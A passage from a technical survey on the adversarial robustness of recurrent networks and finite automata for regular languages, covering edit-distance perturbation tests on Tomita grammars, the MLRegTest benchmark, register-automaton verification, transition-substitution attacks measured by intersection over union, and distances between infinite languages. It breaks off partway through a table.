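The graph for a string of length 200 and a four-state DFA has only 804 nodes, and the work grows in proportion to the string's length. Robert Wagner achieved this linear time in *Order n correction for regular languages* (1974), which presents the problem as spelling correction. Wagner and Seiferas, in *Correcting Counter-Automaton-Recognizable Languages* (1978), explicitly treated a harder version as a shortest-distance problem on a graph. Wang and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic when they blame edit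 distance for how much computation their own tests take and call computing it NP-hard. Wagner and Fischer, in *The String-to-String Correction Problem*, compute the distance between two strings in time proportional to the product of their lengths. The paper by Backurs and Indyk that Wang and colleagues cite here is about whether any algorithm can be much faster than that.

A network also has a radius, but it has no small graph to search, so a tester has to run it on the edited strings one by one. If the network classifies x correctly but its radius at x is smaller than the DFA's, it has changed its label on some string whose true label stayed the same. If its radius is larger, it has kept its label on some string whose true label changed, like the stubborn model of the previous section. Equal radii don't rule out either kind of error farther away.

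### Five recurrent networks in 2018

Wang and colleagues searched for failures where the network changes its label too early. They measured adversarial accuracy, the share of correctly classified test strings for which no permitted, label-preserving edit makes the network misclassify them. Their procedure for accepted strings has five steps.

1. Draw T strings of length N that the network and the DFA both accept.
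2. For each one, generate all strings within the permitted edit distance.
3. Discard those that the DFA rejects.
4. Run the network on the others. If it rejects any of them, count the original string as a failure and go on to the next.
5. Compute 1 − (number of failures)/T.

The last line of the published algorithm divides by N, the string length, instead of T. This must be a misprint. Wang and colleagues used strings of length 200 in batches of 100, so the printed formula could never give a score below 1 − 100/200 = 0.5, but they report a score of 0.04.

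The experiments used only Tomita-3, Tomita-4 and Tomita-7. They covered five architectures: the second-order RNN, the Elman network (the simple design with the tanh update), the GRU, the LSTM and the MI-RNN, which multiplies the contributions of the input and the hidden vector instead of adding them. With one edit permitted, there were 30 trials per network, each with 100 accepted and 100 rejected strings.

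| Grammar | True label | Second-order | Elman | MI-RNN | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomita-3 | accept | 1.00 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tomita-3 | reject | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Tomita-4 | accept | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tomita-4 | reject | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tomita-7 | accept | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Tomita-7 | reject | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

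Twenty-five of the 30 scores are 1.00. Wang and colleagues conclude that the second-order RNN and the MI-RNN are the most robust because the search found no failure for either. But apart from the Elman network's score of 0.04, the gaps between architectures are at most a few points. The 30 trials draw new strings without retraining the network, so they don't measure how much the scores would vary between training runs.

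The perfect scores on rejected strings are weak evidence of robustness. A random rejected string of length 200 is about 14 edits away from the nearest string in Tomita-4, so a single edit still leaves it far from being accepted. A network that rejected every long string would also score 1.00 on these strings. Wang and colleagues' definition allows perturbations up to the string's full radius. Using it would have made the test much harder, but the number of strings to try grows from about 500 at one edit to more than 100,000 at two.

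The score of 0.04 may come from the length of the test strings rather than from the edits, the problem described in the previous section. If each accepted string had 100 admissible neighbours, an independent error rate of about 3% per neighbour would be enough to produce that score. The Elman network's perfect score on rejected Tomita-3 strings would fit a hidden vector that drifts towards "reject" as the string gets longer. Wang and colleagues repeated the test at lengths from 100 to 200, but these scores don't show how the network would do at the lengths it was trained on.

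The experiment doesn't support a simple link between robustness and average edit distance either. Three of the five networks had failures on Tomita-7, even though it has the largest average edit distance of the three grammars and so should be the easiest to learn robustly. Wang and colleagues suggest that its training data encouraged overfitting because it had very unequal numbers of accepted and rejected strings.

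### How closely extracted automata followed their networks

All of this relied on the true DFA as oracle. An extracted DFA can take its place only if its fidelity is high. When a network and its extracted DFA are both perfect on the test set, fidelity is 1 by definition, so Wang and colleagues made the networks imperfect on purpose. They flipped the labels of four training strings, two accepted and two rejected, trained each network on the result, and extracted a DFA with 20 clusters. These are the fidelities on the test set, from a single trial:

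| Grammar | Second-order | Elman | MI-RNN | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomita-3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tomita-4 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Tomita-7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the 0.40 to the MI-RNN's greater sensitivity to noise in the training labels. But the noisy MI-RNN was still right on 99% of the Tomita-7 strings. If its DFA agreed with it on only 40%, the DFA itself was right on about 40%, so most of the errors must have come from extraction. Their follow-up also suggests this, since fidelity rose as they increased the number of clusters from 6 to 30.

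A robustness test that used that DFA as the oracle would be nearly meaningless. Yet the MI-RNN was one of the two architectures with perfect adversarial accuracy when the true DFA was the oracle. A network with a robust architecture can therefore yield a useless surrogate, so anyone without the true DFA has to measure the surrogate's fidelity before trusting any robustness score.

### Test strings from both sides of the boundary

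*MLRegTest* (van der Poel, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that puts its hardest test strings at the boundary. It contains data sets for 1,800 regular languages over alphabets of 4, 16 and 64 symbols. Their minimal DFAs have between 2 and 613 states, with a median of 11. The languages are grouped into 16 classes by the logic needed to define them. Languages that only forbid certain substrings, such as Tomita-4, belong to one of the simplest classes.

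Each training set has 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 strings of length 20 to 29, half of them accepted. Each language has four test sets, none of which shares a string with the training data. Two contain random strings. The other two, which van der Poel and colleagues call adversarial, contain pairs of strings at edit distance 1, one accepted and one rejected. A much shorter example of such a pair, for Tomita-4, is abbab and abbbb. To sample the pairs evenly, the researchers composed three machines: one for the complement of the language, one that relates all strings one edit apart, and one for the language itself. Every path through the resulting machine gives one such pair.

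They trained 21,600 networks, one for each combination of language, training size and architecture, and measured accuracy on all four test sets.

| Test set | Length | All networks | Simple RNN | GRU | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 20–29 | 0.944 | 0.948 | 0.976 | 0.947 | 0.961 |
| Random | 31–50 | 0.888 | 0.850 | 0.966 | 0.911 | 0.881 |
| Boundary pairs | 20–29 | 0.781 | 0.714 | 0.845 | 0.748 | 0.758 |
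| Boundary pairs | 31–50 | 0.734 | 0.662 | 0.846 | 0.713 | 0.690 |

(The column for all networks is not the plain mean of the other four, probably because the two published tables weight the languages differently.)

These figures separate the two effects that the 2018 experiment mixed. Switching from random strings to boundary pairs lowers the score by about 16 points at the training lengths, where length cannot be the cause. Switching from short to long random strings lowers it by about 6. For the GRU, length makes almost no difference on either type of test, but switching to boundary pairs lowers the score by 12 or 13 points.

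A score of 0.781 is also worse than it looks, because a network that gives both members of every pair the same label scores 0.5. The stubborn model does this, so it doesn't pass here. A network that scores 0.781 gets both strings right in somewhere between 56% and 78% of pairs.

Languages that count a symbol modulo a prime, such as "an even number of a's", are one of two exceptions to the general pattern, in that length lowers accuracy more than closeness to the boundary does. This makes sense because one edit can always change the count, so every random string already lies at the boundary, as in Tomita-5. These languages are also among the hardest, though their DFAs are tiny. In one example, "an even number of a's" with 16 symbols and only 1,000 training strings, the GRU reached 99.96% on long boundary pairs and the transformer 80.92%, while the LSTM and simple RNN did no better than guessing.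 Across the whole benchmark, the number of states in the DFA correlates only weakly with accuracy (−0.10).

The averages include networks that saw only 1,000 training strings, so part of the drop in accuracy reflects incomplete learning. The pairs also depend only on the language and were not chosen to attack any particular network, so the scores measure average accuracy near the boundary, not the worst case that adversarial accuracy is meant to capture. Weiss and colleagues showed that searches guided by an extracted automaton can find errors even in networks with perfect test scores.

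*Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (2024) plots a transformer's loss on rejected strings against their edit distance from the language, rather than only comparing random strings with boundary strings. For both languages examined, the loss was highest near one and two edits, although the training data contained many such near misses. The RNN and the LSTM were almost perfect on the same task. The plot covers only 50 rejected strings, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

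### Sequences of numbers

The correct label for a sequence of prices or sensor readings often depends on how one number compares with an earlier one. A DFA cannot store a number for later comparison. Labelling its transitions with intervals, as Slimi and colleagues do, doesn't help, because no fixed interval means "larger than the last value". Hong, Jiang and colleagues use register automata instead in *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences* (2025, revised 2026).

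A register automaton has finitely many states and a fixed number of registers, each holding one number. Each transition has a condition, which compares the incoming number with registers and constants, and an update, which may store the number. To recognise strictly increasing sequences, the automaton needs one register for the previous number. If a new number is larger than the stored one, the automaton stores it and continues. Otherwise, it rejects the sequence.

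Hong and colleagues measure the size of a change with a second automaton, which reads the original sequence and a candidate side by side and adds up a cost. A register automaton is robust at a sequence if it gives the same label to every candidate whose cost is below a chosen limit. As with the DFA, they turn this into a shortest-path problem, but the obvious graph is infinite because the candidate may contain any rational number.

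The solution is to show that a finite set of numbers is enough:

1. Fix the order in which the machine takes its transitions. The conditions then only compare numbers of the candidate with each other or with constants, and the cost is a linear function of those numbers.
2. A linear function on a bounded region with flat sides reaches its minimum at a corner.
3. At a corner, every number equals one of the constants, either directly or through a chain of equalities. If some group of numbers had no such link, one could shift the whole group slightly up or down without violating any condition, and the point would not be a corner.
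4. It is therefore enough to try 0, the numbers in the original sequence, the constants in the automata, and an upper and a lower bound.

Each node of the finite graph combines a position, a state and the contents of the registers, and Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm finds the closest candidate. Strict inequalities require some extra bookkeeping. If a number must fall from 5 to below 3, for example, the change must exceed 2 but can be arbitrarily close to it, so the checker returns a candidate within any chosen margin of that limit. The running time is polynomial for a fixed number of registers but grows exponentially with that number.

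The graph can contain cycles, so nothing limits the length of a counterexample in advance. This matters most for dynamic time warping, a distance that can match one number to several. The sequence 1, 1, 2, 3 is at distance 0 from 1, 2, 3, because both 1s match the same 1, but it is not strictly increasing. A checker that fixes the length at three would miss this counterexample.

### From the surrogate to the network

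Checking a recurrent network directly over sequences of every length is impossible in general. Even the emptiness problem, which asks whether the network accepts any input at all, is undecidable (Bollig, 2026, *Verification of Neural Networks*). Hong and colleagues therefore learn a register automaton from the network's outputs and check the automaton instead.

They do so in up to ten rounds, each time drawing 600 new sequences from a reference distribution and comparing the surrogate's labels with the network's. For each sequence on which the labels agree, they run the checker to look for a nearby sequence that changes the surrogate's label. If the checker finds one, they run the network on it. If the network's label changes too, the sequence is a concrete counterexample, and they report the network as non-robust. Otherwise the counterexample is spurious, and they add it to the training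 data for the next surrogate. They accept a surrogate when it disagrees with the network on at most 30 of the 600 sequences (the 95% target) and the checker finds no label change near the others.

The number 600 comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error:

n = ln(1/ε) / (2γ²), rounded up, with ε = γ = 0.05.

With this sample size, the chance of accepting a surrogate whose true agreement is below 90% is at most 5% in any one round, but over ten rounds the bound could add up to 50% in the worst case. Hong and colleagues note that a stricter error limit per round would fix this and would require about 460 more sequences each time, but their experiments used 600 sequences per round.

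An LSTM and a transformer were each tested on 19 tasks: seven languages modelled on the Tomita grammars, eleven trend patterns such as "two peaks", and recognising the digit 1 in MNIST images from only the average brightness of each row. The networks were at least 97.75% accurate on the first 18 tasks and at least 98.5% on MNIST. The learned automata reached at least 99.4% on 17 of the first 18 tasks. On the other, a counting language similar to Tomita-5, the best automaton reached 79.0%. On MNIST, the automata reached 95.37%.

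| Distance | Permitted change | Surrogate accepted | Network refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last letter | final number moves by less than 1 | 21 | 14 | 3 |
| Manhattan | all changes add up to less than 1 | 15 | 19 | 4 |
| Hamming | one number replaced | 2 | 35 | 1 |
| Edit distance | one replacement, insertion or deletion | 0 | 36 | 2 |
| Time warping | differences after alignment add up to less than 1 | 0 | 38 | 0 |

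Of the 190 runs, 38 ended with an accepted surrogate and 142 with a counterexample that the network confirmed. Most acceptances came from trend patterns under small changes to the numbers. The surrogates for both MNIST networks were accepted when only the last row could change, but the same networks were not robust under Hamming distance or time warping. For the language most similar to the running example, in which no symbol may occur three times in a row, the runs ended in refutation for both networks at all five distances.

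The procedure reports robustness as "refuted" under the constant-in-the-ball definition, without checking the counterexample's true label. Even a perfect network fails this definition wherever a permitted change alters the true label. Under time warping, abbab and abbbab are at distance 0 from each other, and in 26 of the 38 time-warping runs the counterexample was at distance 0 from the original string. The network's label does change in all 142 counterexamples, but many of those changes may be correct. The result is still useful to a trader who wants to know whether a signal would survive a small movement in price, which is the use that Hong and colleagues describe.

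Accepting a surrogate can also mislead in the opposite direction. Both networks for the third language, an odd number of a's followed by an even number of b's, yielded accepted surrogates under Hamming distance. Yet any string in that language can be taken out of it by replacing a single symbol. Either the 600 sequences included almost no strings from the language, or the surrogate was wrong about those strings' neighbours. In both cases, the acceptance is little evidence of robustness near the boundary of that language.

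Even a sound acceptance applies only to the surrogate. The checker proves that the surrogate's label is stable around the sampled sequences, and the procedure runs the network on a nearby sequence only if the surrogate's label changes there. The procedure therefore misses any isolated error near a sampled sequence that the network makes and the surrogate does not, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge. Certificates computed on the network itself avoid this problem, but they require access to its weights and usually fix the input length in advance.

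## The adversarial model: perturbing transitions instead of inputs

The searches described so far change the string and keep the classifier fixed, so they need an oracle to check whether each change preserves the label. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues changed the DFA instead. Every string keeps the label that the original DFA gives it, so this approach doesn't need that check. The altered DFA makes an error whenever it labels a string differently.

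The two problems look almost the same on paper:

perturb the input: maximise L(x, f) over all x with |x − x₀| ≤ ε;

perturb the model: maximise Σ L(x, f) over all f with |f − f₀| ≤ ε, where the sum runs over a fixed set X of strings.

The first problem's solution is a string, while the second's is an adversarial model, a slightly altered copy of the classifier f₀ whose behaviour differs as much as possible from the original. Solving the second problem also shows which transitions matter most. Zhang and colleagues use the term transition importance for how much redirecting a transition changes the accepted language.

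Zhang and colleagues also consider attacks on the state machines inside compilers, chip designs, lifts and cash machines. Such an attacker would need to change the machine itself, which requires much more power than choosing its input, and the paper demonstrates no such attack. Its experiments are better read as a sensitivity analysis. Zhang and colleagues don't try the same search on neural networks, because a network's weights, layers and hyperparameters can be changed in an enormous number of ways.

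### The smallest change to a machine

The smallest change to a DFA's transitions is a transition substitution, which redirects one transition to a different target. Every state already has a transition for each symbol, so none can be added, and deleting one would leave the machine without a next state. Zhang and colleagues treat deletion as redirecting the transition to an absorbing state, and they treat a change to a state as a set of changes to its transitions.

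The notation 2a→3 means that state 2's a-transition now leads to state 3. In the matrix A_a of Tomita-4, the substitution 2a→2 changes the second row from (1, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0, 0). Two entries change by 1, so the squared differences add up to 2. The optimisation problem fixes this total at 2 over both matrices, which permits exactly one substitution.

Several further constraints apply:

- The accepting states stay the same.
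- An absorbing state keeps its own transitions, and no substitution may redirect a transition into it or away from it.
- The altered machine has no new absorbing state.
- The altered machine is strongly connected, which means that every state can be reached from every other.

The last two are hard to write as equations, so Zhang and colleagues checked them by hand after each run.

These rules exclude some changes worth studying. They rule out deleting a transition, because that means redirecting it into the absorbing state. They also rule out the engineer's mistake described earlier, 4a→1 in Tomita-4, which is a realistic fault with a large effect but alters an absorbing state.

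Under the rules on accepting and absorbing states, Tomita-4 has five transitions that can be redirected (1a, 1b, 2a, 2b and 3a). Each has two possible new targets, so there are ten possible substitutions.

### Counting the strings that two machines share

Zhang and colleagues measure the damage with intersection over union (IoU), the number of strings that both machines accept divided by the number that at least one accepts. The IoU is 1 if the two languages are identical and 0 if they have no string in common.

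Comparing only the number of strings each machine accepts would miss some changes to the language. In Tomita-5, redirecting the start state's a-transition to the state that b leads to doesn't change how many strings of each length are accepted. But at length 2, the original machine accepts aa and bb, while the altered one accepts ab and bb. At every even length from 2 on, each language shares half of its strings with the other, which gives an IoU of 1/3.

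The matrices from the first section can count the shared strings. We run both machines on the same string and record their states as a pair (i, j). Two machines with four states each have 16 such pairs. The Kronecker product A_a ⊗ Â_a, where the hat marks the altered machine, is the 16 × 16 matrix made by replacing each entry of A_a with that entry times the whole matrix Â_a. Its entry in row (i, j) and column (k, l) is 1 exactly when a takes the original from i to k and the altered machine from j to l. We do the same for b and add the results:

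K = A_a ⊗ Â_a + A_b ⊗ Â_b.

The two symbols need separate products because both machines must read the same symbol at each step. As before, powers of the matrix count strings, so the number of strings of length n that both machines accept is

(p ⊗ p) · Kⁿ · (q ⊗ q).

Let I be the sum of these numbers over all lengths from 1 to N.

For the denominator, we place the two machines side by side without any connection between them. With A = A_a + A_b and Â = Â_a + Â_b, this gives the block-diagonal matrix

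```
B  =   A   0
       0   Â
```

If we start in both blocks at once, Bⁿ counts the strings that the original accepts plus the strings that the altered machine accepts. Let S be the sum of these numbers over the same lengths. Each shared string appears twice in S, so the number of strings that at least one machine accepts is S − I, and

IoU = I / (S − I).

The published formula has the equivalent form 1/(S/I − 1). Zhang and colleagues describe the side-by-side machine as representing the union of the two languages, but it counts shared strings twice, and the −1 corrects for this. Their optimisation problem drops the −1 and minimises I/S, which does not change the solution because I/S increases with the IoU.

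### Two substitutions on Tomita-4

The formula is easy to check on the running example. The first substitution, 2a→2, keeps the altered machine in state 2 while it reads a's after a single b, so it treats the next b as if it immediately followed the first. The second substitution, 3a→2, means that an a after bb takes the machine back only one step instead of returning it to the start.

| Length | Original accepts | Accepted after 2a→2 | Accepted after 3a→2 |
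|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 13 | 12 | 13 |
| 5 | 24 | 21 | 23 |
| 1 to 5 together | 50 | 46 | 49 |
| 1 to 20 together | 489,394 | 226,027 | 357,191 |

In both cases, the altered machine accepts only strings that the original also accepts. The intersection is therefore the altered language, the union is the original language, and the IoU is the altered machine's total divided by the original's. Up to length 5, it is 46/50 = 0.92 for 2a→2 and 49/50 = 0.98 for 3a→2. The first string no longer accepted is babb for 2a→2 and bbabb for 3a→2. Up to length 20, the IoU falls to 0.46 for 2a→2 and 0.73 for 3a→2.

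The ratio keeps falling as the length limit grows. The original language grows by a factor of about 1.839 per symbol, but the altered languages grow by only 1.755 and 1.802. Each additional symbol therefore multiplies the ratio by about 0.954 or 0.980, and both ratios tend to 0. Zhang and colleagues' formula sums over all lengths, and they suggest using L'Hôpital's rule when both sums diverge. Taken literally, the formula gives both substitutions a score of 0, so the scores don't show which does more damage.

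This happens for all ten substitutions. Three of them (1b→1, 2b→1 and 2b→2) cut off the path to state 4, so the machine accepts everything, and Tomita-4 is a vanishing share of all strings. The substitution 1b→3 makes state 2 unreachable and rejects every string that contains bb. The other six keep all four states reachable from the start:

| Substitution | IoU up to length 5 | IoU up to length 20 | Growth per symbol |
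|---|---|---|---|
| 1a→2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 1.769 |
| 1a→3 | 0.62 | 0.09 | 1.618 |
| 2a→2 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 1.755 |
| 2a→3 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 1.696 |
| 3a→2 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 1.802 |
| 3a→3 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 1.618 |

The length limit also affects the order. Up to length 5, 1a→2 does more damage than 2a→2, but up to length 20 it does less. The substitution 3a→3 moves from fourth most damaging to second. A ranking of transitions by IoU therefore applies only to a particular length limit, which should be reported with it. The growth rates in the last column don't depend on the limit, but they are the same for 1a→3 and 3a→3, whose IoUs differ at both limits.

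### The optimisation and its results

Zhang and colleagues used numerical optimisation to search for the most damaging substitution. The entries of the altered matrices must be 0 or 1, and the formula raises those matrices to high powers, so the problem is a high-order integer program. Existing solvers handle such programs badly, so the researchers made three simplifications.

1. They cut off the sums at a maximum length, which they give as 20.
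2. They replaced the quotient with the symmetric difference, the number of strings that exactly one of the two machines accepts. In the notation above, this is S − 2I, and they maximised it.
3. They relaxed the matrices from 0/1 to row-stochastic, which means that the entries of a row may be any non-negative numbers that add up to 1. A row such as (1, 0, 0, 0) might become (0.3, 0.6, 0.1, 0), as if the machine chose its next state at random. From the solution they took the entry with the highest probability as the new transition.

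A relaxed problem of this kind is smooth, so standard gradient methods apply, but its solution may not identify a single substitution. For example, the constraint on squared differences is also satisfied if four rows each move half of their weight, and then no transition stands out. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method may miss the true optimum.

They tested it on one grammar from each class and compared the IoU after the optimised substitution with the mean IoU after five random substitutions that they had checked against the constraints. A lower IoU means a more damaging substitution.

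| Grammar | Class | IoU, optimised | IoU, mean of five random substitutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomita-3 | exponential | 0.00148 | 0.342 |
| Tomita-5 | proportional | 0.152 | 0.289 |
| Tomita-7 | polynomial | 0.025 | 0.225 |

All three optimised values are well below the random ones, so some transitions in these machines matter more than others. On Tomita-3, redirecting a single transition leaves the two languages with almost nothing in common.

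The comparison provides less evidence about the method. The mean of five random draws is a weak baseline, since the best of the five would usually beat it. These machines are also small enough to test every allowed substitution. The rules on accepting and absorbing states leave 21 substitutions for Tomita-3, 24 for Tomita-5 and 21 for Tomita-7, and a computer can calculate the IoU of each in a fraction of a second. Zhang and colleagues report no exhaustive search, although it would have shown how close the relaxation came to the true optimum.

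### Checking the results by direct counting

The relaxation did well on Tomita-5. The most damaging of the 24 substitutions keeps the machine in the same state when it reads an a after an odd number of a's and an even number of b's. Exchanging a and b gives an equally damaging substitution. The IoU is 36,822/241,642 = 0.152, which matches the published value. Across the 24 substitutions, the IoU ranges from about 0.15 to 0.43 and averages about 0.27, so the five random draws were fairly typical.

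That match depends on counting strings only up to length 19. If strings of length 20 are included, the same substitution has an IoU of 0.189. The value jumps because Tomita-5 accepts only strings of even length, so going from 19 to 20 adds a large group of strings to the original language. The Tomita-7 value also fits a limit of 19 and would be 0.016 at 20. Presumably the program summed 20 terms starting with the empty string.

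Tomita-7, the language `b*a*b*a*`, has one accepting state for each of its four blocks, numbered 1 to 4, and an absorbing state 5. Zhang and colleagues identify 4a→1 as the most damaging substitution. It lets the machine start again after the fourth block and so accept many more strings. The count matches their published IoU of 0.025. However, 3a→1 is more damaging, with an IoU of 0.006 at the same limit of 19. It makes state 4 unreachable, so the machine never reaches state 5 and accepts every string.

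Only the requirement of strong connectivity rules out 3a→1, and no machine with an absorbing state can meet it, because nothing leads out of that state. Applying the requirement only to the other states would be too strict for Tomita-7. Its four accepting states lead only forward, from 1 to 2 to 3 to 4, so the only single substitution that connects them all in both directions is 4a→1. With only one permitted substitution, nobody could have drawn five random ones with a mean of 0.225. The rule that Zhang and colleagues applied by hand must have been looser, perhaps only that every state stays reachable, and the result for Tomita-7 depends on that rule.

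For Tomita-3, the relaxation missed a much better substitution. Its DFA has five states:

| State | What the machine has read | After a | After b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start, accept) | an even run of a's, perhaps followed by b's | 2 | 1 |
| 2 (accept) | an odd run of a's | 1 | 3 |
| 3 (reject) | an odd run of a's, then an odd run of b's | 5 | 4 |
| 4 (accept) | an odd run of a's, then an even run of b's | 2 | 3 |
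| 5 (reject) | a violation of the rule | 5 | 5 |

With the change 1a→3, the only strings that both machines accept consist entirely of b's, because the first a puts the machines out of step and they never both accept after that. Up to length 20, both machines accept 20 of the 244,270 strings that at least one accepts, for an IoU of 0.00008. With a limit of 19, the IoU is 0.00014, still less than a tenth of the published optimum. States 1 to 4 can all reach one another after the change, so even the strict version of the rule permits the change.

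The change of objective may explain the miss. Zhang and colleagues argue that maximising the symmetric difference captures the same idea as minimising the IoU, but the two can rank substitutions in opposite orders. The substitution 2b→4, which also keeps states 1 to 4 connected, makes the machine accept many new strings:

| Tomita-3, up to length 20 | Accepted by both | Accepted by exactly one | IoU |
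|---|---|---|---|
| 1a→3 | 20 | 244,250 | 0.00008 |
| 2b→4 | 46,365 | 828,058 | 0.053 |

2b→4 is more than three times as damaging by symmetric difference, but several hundred times less damaging by IoU. A search that maximises the symmetric difference tends to favour substitutions that enlarge the language, because a substitution can remove only a few strings from a small language but can add many.

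### The same idea for machines that move at random

Row-stochastic matrices are only a computational device for a DFA, but they exactly describe a Markov chain, which moves from state to state at random with a fixed probability for each transition. *Adversarial Robustness Verification and Attack Synthesis in Stochastic Systems* (Oakley, Oprea and Tripakis, 2021) defines adversarial changes to such a chain. An attacker may alter the transition probabilities as long as the new matrix stays within a distance ε of the old one. The chain is robust with tolerance δ if no permitted change lowers the probability of some desired outcome by more than δ. The outcome might be a message arriving within a certain number of steps.

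Oakley and colleagues distinguish attackers who can only adjust existing transitions from attackers who can create new ones. In their example, a network protocol has senders wait for a random time after a collision. An attacker who can only adjust transitions can make a sender wait longer than necessary. An attacker who can create transitions can send a false acknowledgement, which moves the sender straight to its final state without transmitting, so the message is lost. Substituting a transition in a DFA usually amounts to creating a new one, since it often connects two states that had no direct link.

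They find the worst change by numerical optimisation, either recomputing the outcome's probability for each candidate change or deriving a formula for the probability once and minimising it. Using the formula is faster when the attacker controls few transitions, and recomputing is faster when the attacker controls many. As in the work on DFAs, a designer can use the result to see which components matter most under attack.

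A transition substitution is also a coarse change. A DFA that reads random symbols is a Markov chain with the matrix (A_a + A_b)/2. The smallest possible change to the DFA's transitions, a single substitution, moves a probability of ½ from one entry to another, whereas one of the worked examples in Oakley and colleagues allows the attacker only 0.1. IoU and the probability of acceptance also measure damage differently. The altered Tomita-5 machine with an IoU of 1/3 accepts a random string of any given length with exactly the same probability as the original, so a test based only on the probability of acceptance would detect no damage.

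### Distances between infinite languages

The IoU depends on an arbitrary length limit, so a distance between whole infinite languages would be better. The IoU is also called the Jaccard index, and 1 − IoU the Jaccard distance. *Regular Language Distance and Entropy* (Parker, Yancey and Yancey, 2016) examines extending the Jaccard distance to infinite regular languages.

The limit may not exist. If we compare a* with (aa)* one length at a time, the languages agree completely at even lengths and not at all at odd lengths. Counting all strings up to a maximum length doesn't always solve this problem. For the most damaging substitution on Tomita-5, the IoU approaches 2/11 when the maximum length is even and 1/7 when it is odd.

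Parker and colleagues solve this by averaging the Jaccard distance over every limit from 1 to n and letting n go to infinity. They call the result the Cesàro Jaccard distance and prove that it exists for every pair of regular languages. For the Tomita-5 substitution, it is 1 − ½(2/11 + 1/7), or about 0.84.

For most pairs of languages, however, the distance is 0 or 1 because of how fast the languages grow. Parker and colleagues measure this growth by a language's entropy h, the limit of (1/n)·log₂ of the number of its strings up to length n. (This is not the entropy of the first section, though both are about 0.88 for Tomita-4.) If the intersection has a lower entropy than the union, the shared strings become a vanishing fraction of the union, and the distance is 1. If the symmetric difference has a lower entropy than the union, the distance is 0. An intermediate value requires both languages,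 their intersection, their union and their symmetric difference to have the same entropy. Tomita-5 and its altered copies can meet this condition because they all contain a fixed share of all strings, at least at even lengths. For Tomita-4, the distance is 1 for all ten substitutions.

A natural next step is to compare the entropies themselves and divide the entropy of the symmetric difference by that of the union. Parker and colleagues show that this is no better, since it equals 1 whenever the two languages have different entropies. They propose the entropy sum instead:

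H_S(L₁, L₂) = h(strings only in L₁) + h(strings only in L₂).

The entropy sum exists for every pair of regular languages and can be computed in polynomial time from the eigenvalues of the machines' matrices. It also separates adding strings from removing them. For the three Tomita-4 substitutions that make the machine accept everything, the entropy sum is 1. For the six in the table above, it is 0.88, because they only remove strings, and the number of removed strings grows as fast as the original language. The entropy sum therefore still cannot rank 2a→2 against 3a→2. Parker and colleagues prove a result that applies here: if one of two languages has fewer than exponentially many strings that are not in the other, no third language lies strictly between them under this distance.

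Another option is to keep all lengths but give longer strings less weight. *Convex Language Semantics for Nondeterministic Probabilistic Automata* (2018) defines a distance of this kind for languages in which every string has a weight between 0 and 1. For ordinary languages over {a, b}, it amounts to

d_c = Σ cⁿ · (share of strings of length n that exactly one language contains),

where c is below 1. For two DFAs, the sum is a geometric series of matrices, so a single matrix inversion gives its exact value, with no need to cut it off. With c = 0.9, the distance from Tomita-4 is 0.76 for 2a→2 and 0.30 for 3a→2, which agrees with the order by IoU. For 1a→2 it is 0.86, so this substitution now appears more damaging than 2a→2, the reverse of the order by IoU up to length 20. The choice of c has replaced the choice of a maximum length, and it still decides how much the long strings count.

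Fisman and Meirom, in *Asymptotic Hausdorff and Language Similarity*, object to all such measures because they ignore how similar individual strings are. The languages ba* and ca* have no string in common, so their Jaccard distance is 1, yet one edit turns any string of one into a string of the other. Fisman and Meirom instead measure the fraction of a long string that one must edit to move it from one language into the other. Among strings of length at least k in the first language, they take the one that needs the largest fraction of edits, and then let k grow. They do the same in the other direction and keep the larger value. The distance between a* and (ab)* is ½, since about half of the symbols need editing, while the distance between ba* and ca* is 0. Computing this distance is PSPACE-hard if the automata may be nondeterministic, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

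This distance suits the repair of strings better than the study of altered machines. After any of the 24 substitutions in Tomita-5, the altered machine can still reach its accepting state from every other state in at most three steps. Appending up to three symbols therefore turns any string into one that the altered machine accepts, and the same is true of the original machine. Three edits are a negligible fraction of a long string, so all 24 substitutions have distance 0. Even the complement of Tomita-5, which gives every string the opposite label, is at distance 0 from Tomita-5. The IoU with a stated maximum length or a discounted sum with a stated c is better for measuring how many labels an altered transition would change, because both count the disagreements.

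## What makes a state or a transition critical

Three of the substitutions on Tomita-4, 1a→2, 2a→2 and 3a→2, make the same mistake of sending the machine to state 2 instead of state 1, but their IoUs on strings up to length 5 are 0.88, 0.92 and 0.98. An exact formula for the change in the number of accepted strings explains the difference.

### An exact formula for the change

Suppose a substitution redirects one transition of state s from state t to state t′. For strings of length N and each i from 0 to N, let hybrid i be the machine that uses the altered transitions for the first i symbols and the original ones for the rest. Hybrid 0 is the original machine and hybrid N is the altered one.

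Hybrids i and i + 1 differ only in how they treat symbol i + 1. This matters only if the altered machine is in state s after i symbols and the next symbol is the one whose transition changed. Hybrid i then continues from t and hybrid i + 1 from t′, both with the original transitions. Adding up the differences between neighbouring hybrids gives

change = Σ v̂ᵢ(s) · [c_m(t′) − c_m(t)], with m = N − 1 − i and i running from 0 to N − 1.

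Here v̂ᵢ(s) is the number of strings of length i that bring the altered machine to s, and c_m(t) is the number of strings of length m that the original machine accepts when it starts in t. The formula multiplies the number of strings that reach the source state by the difference between the two target states' acceptance counts.

For 2a→2 and strings of length 5, the terms are as follows.

| Prefix length | Prefixes that reach state 2 (altered machine) | Symbols left after the a | Accepted completions from state 2 | Accepted completions from state 1 | Contribution |
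|---|---|---|---|---|---|
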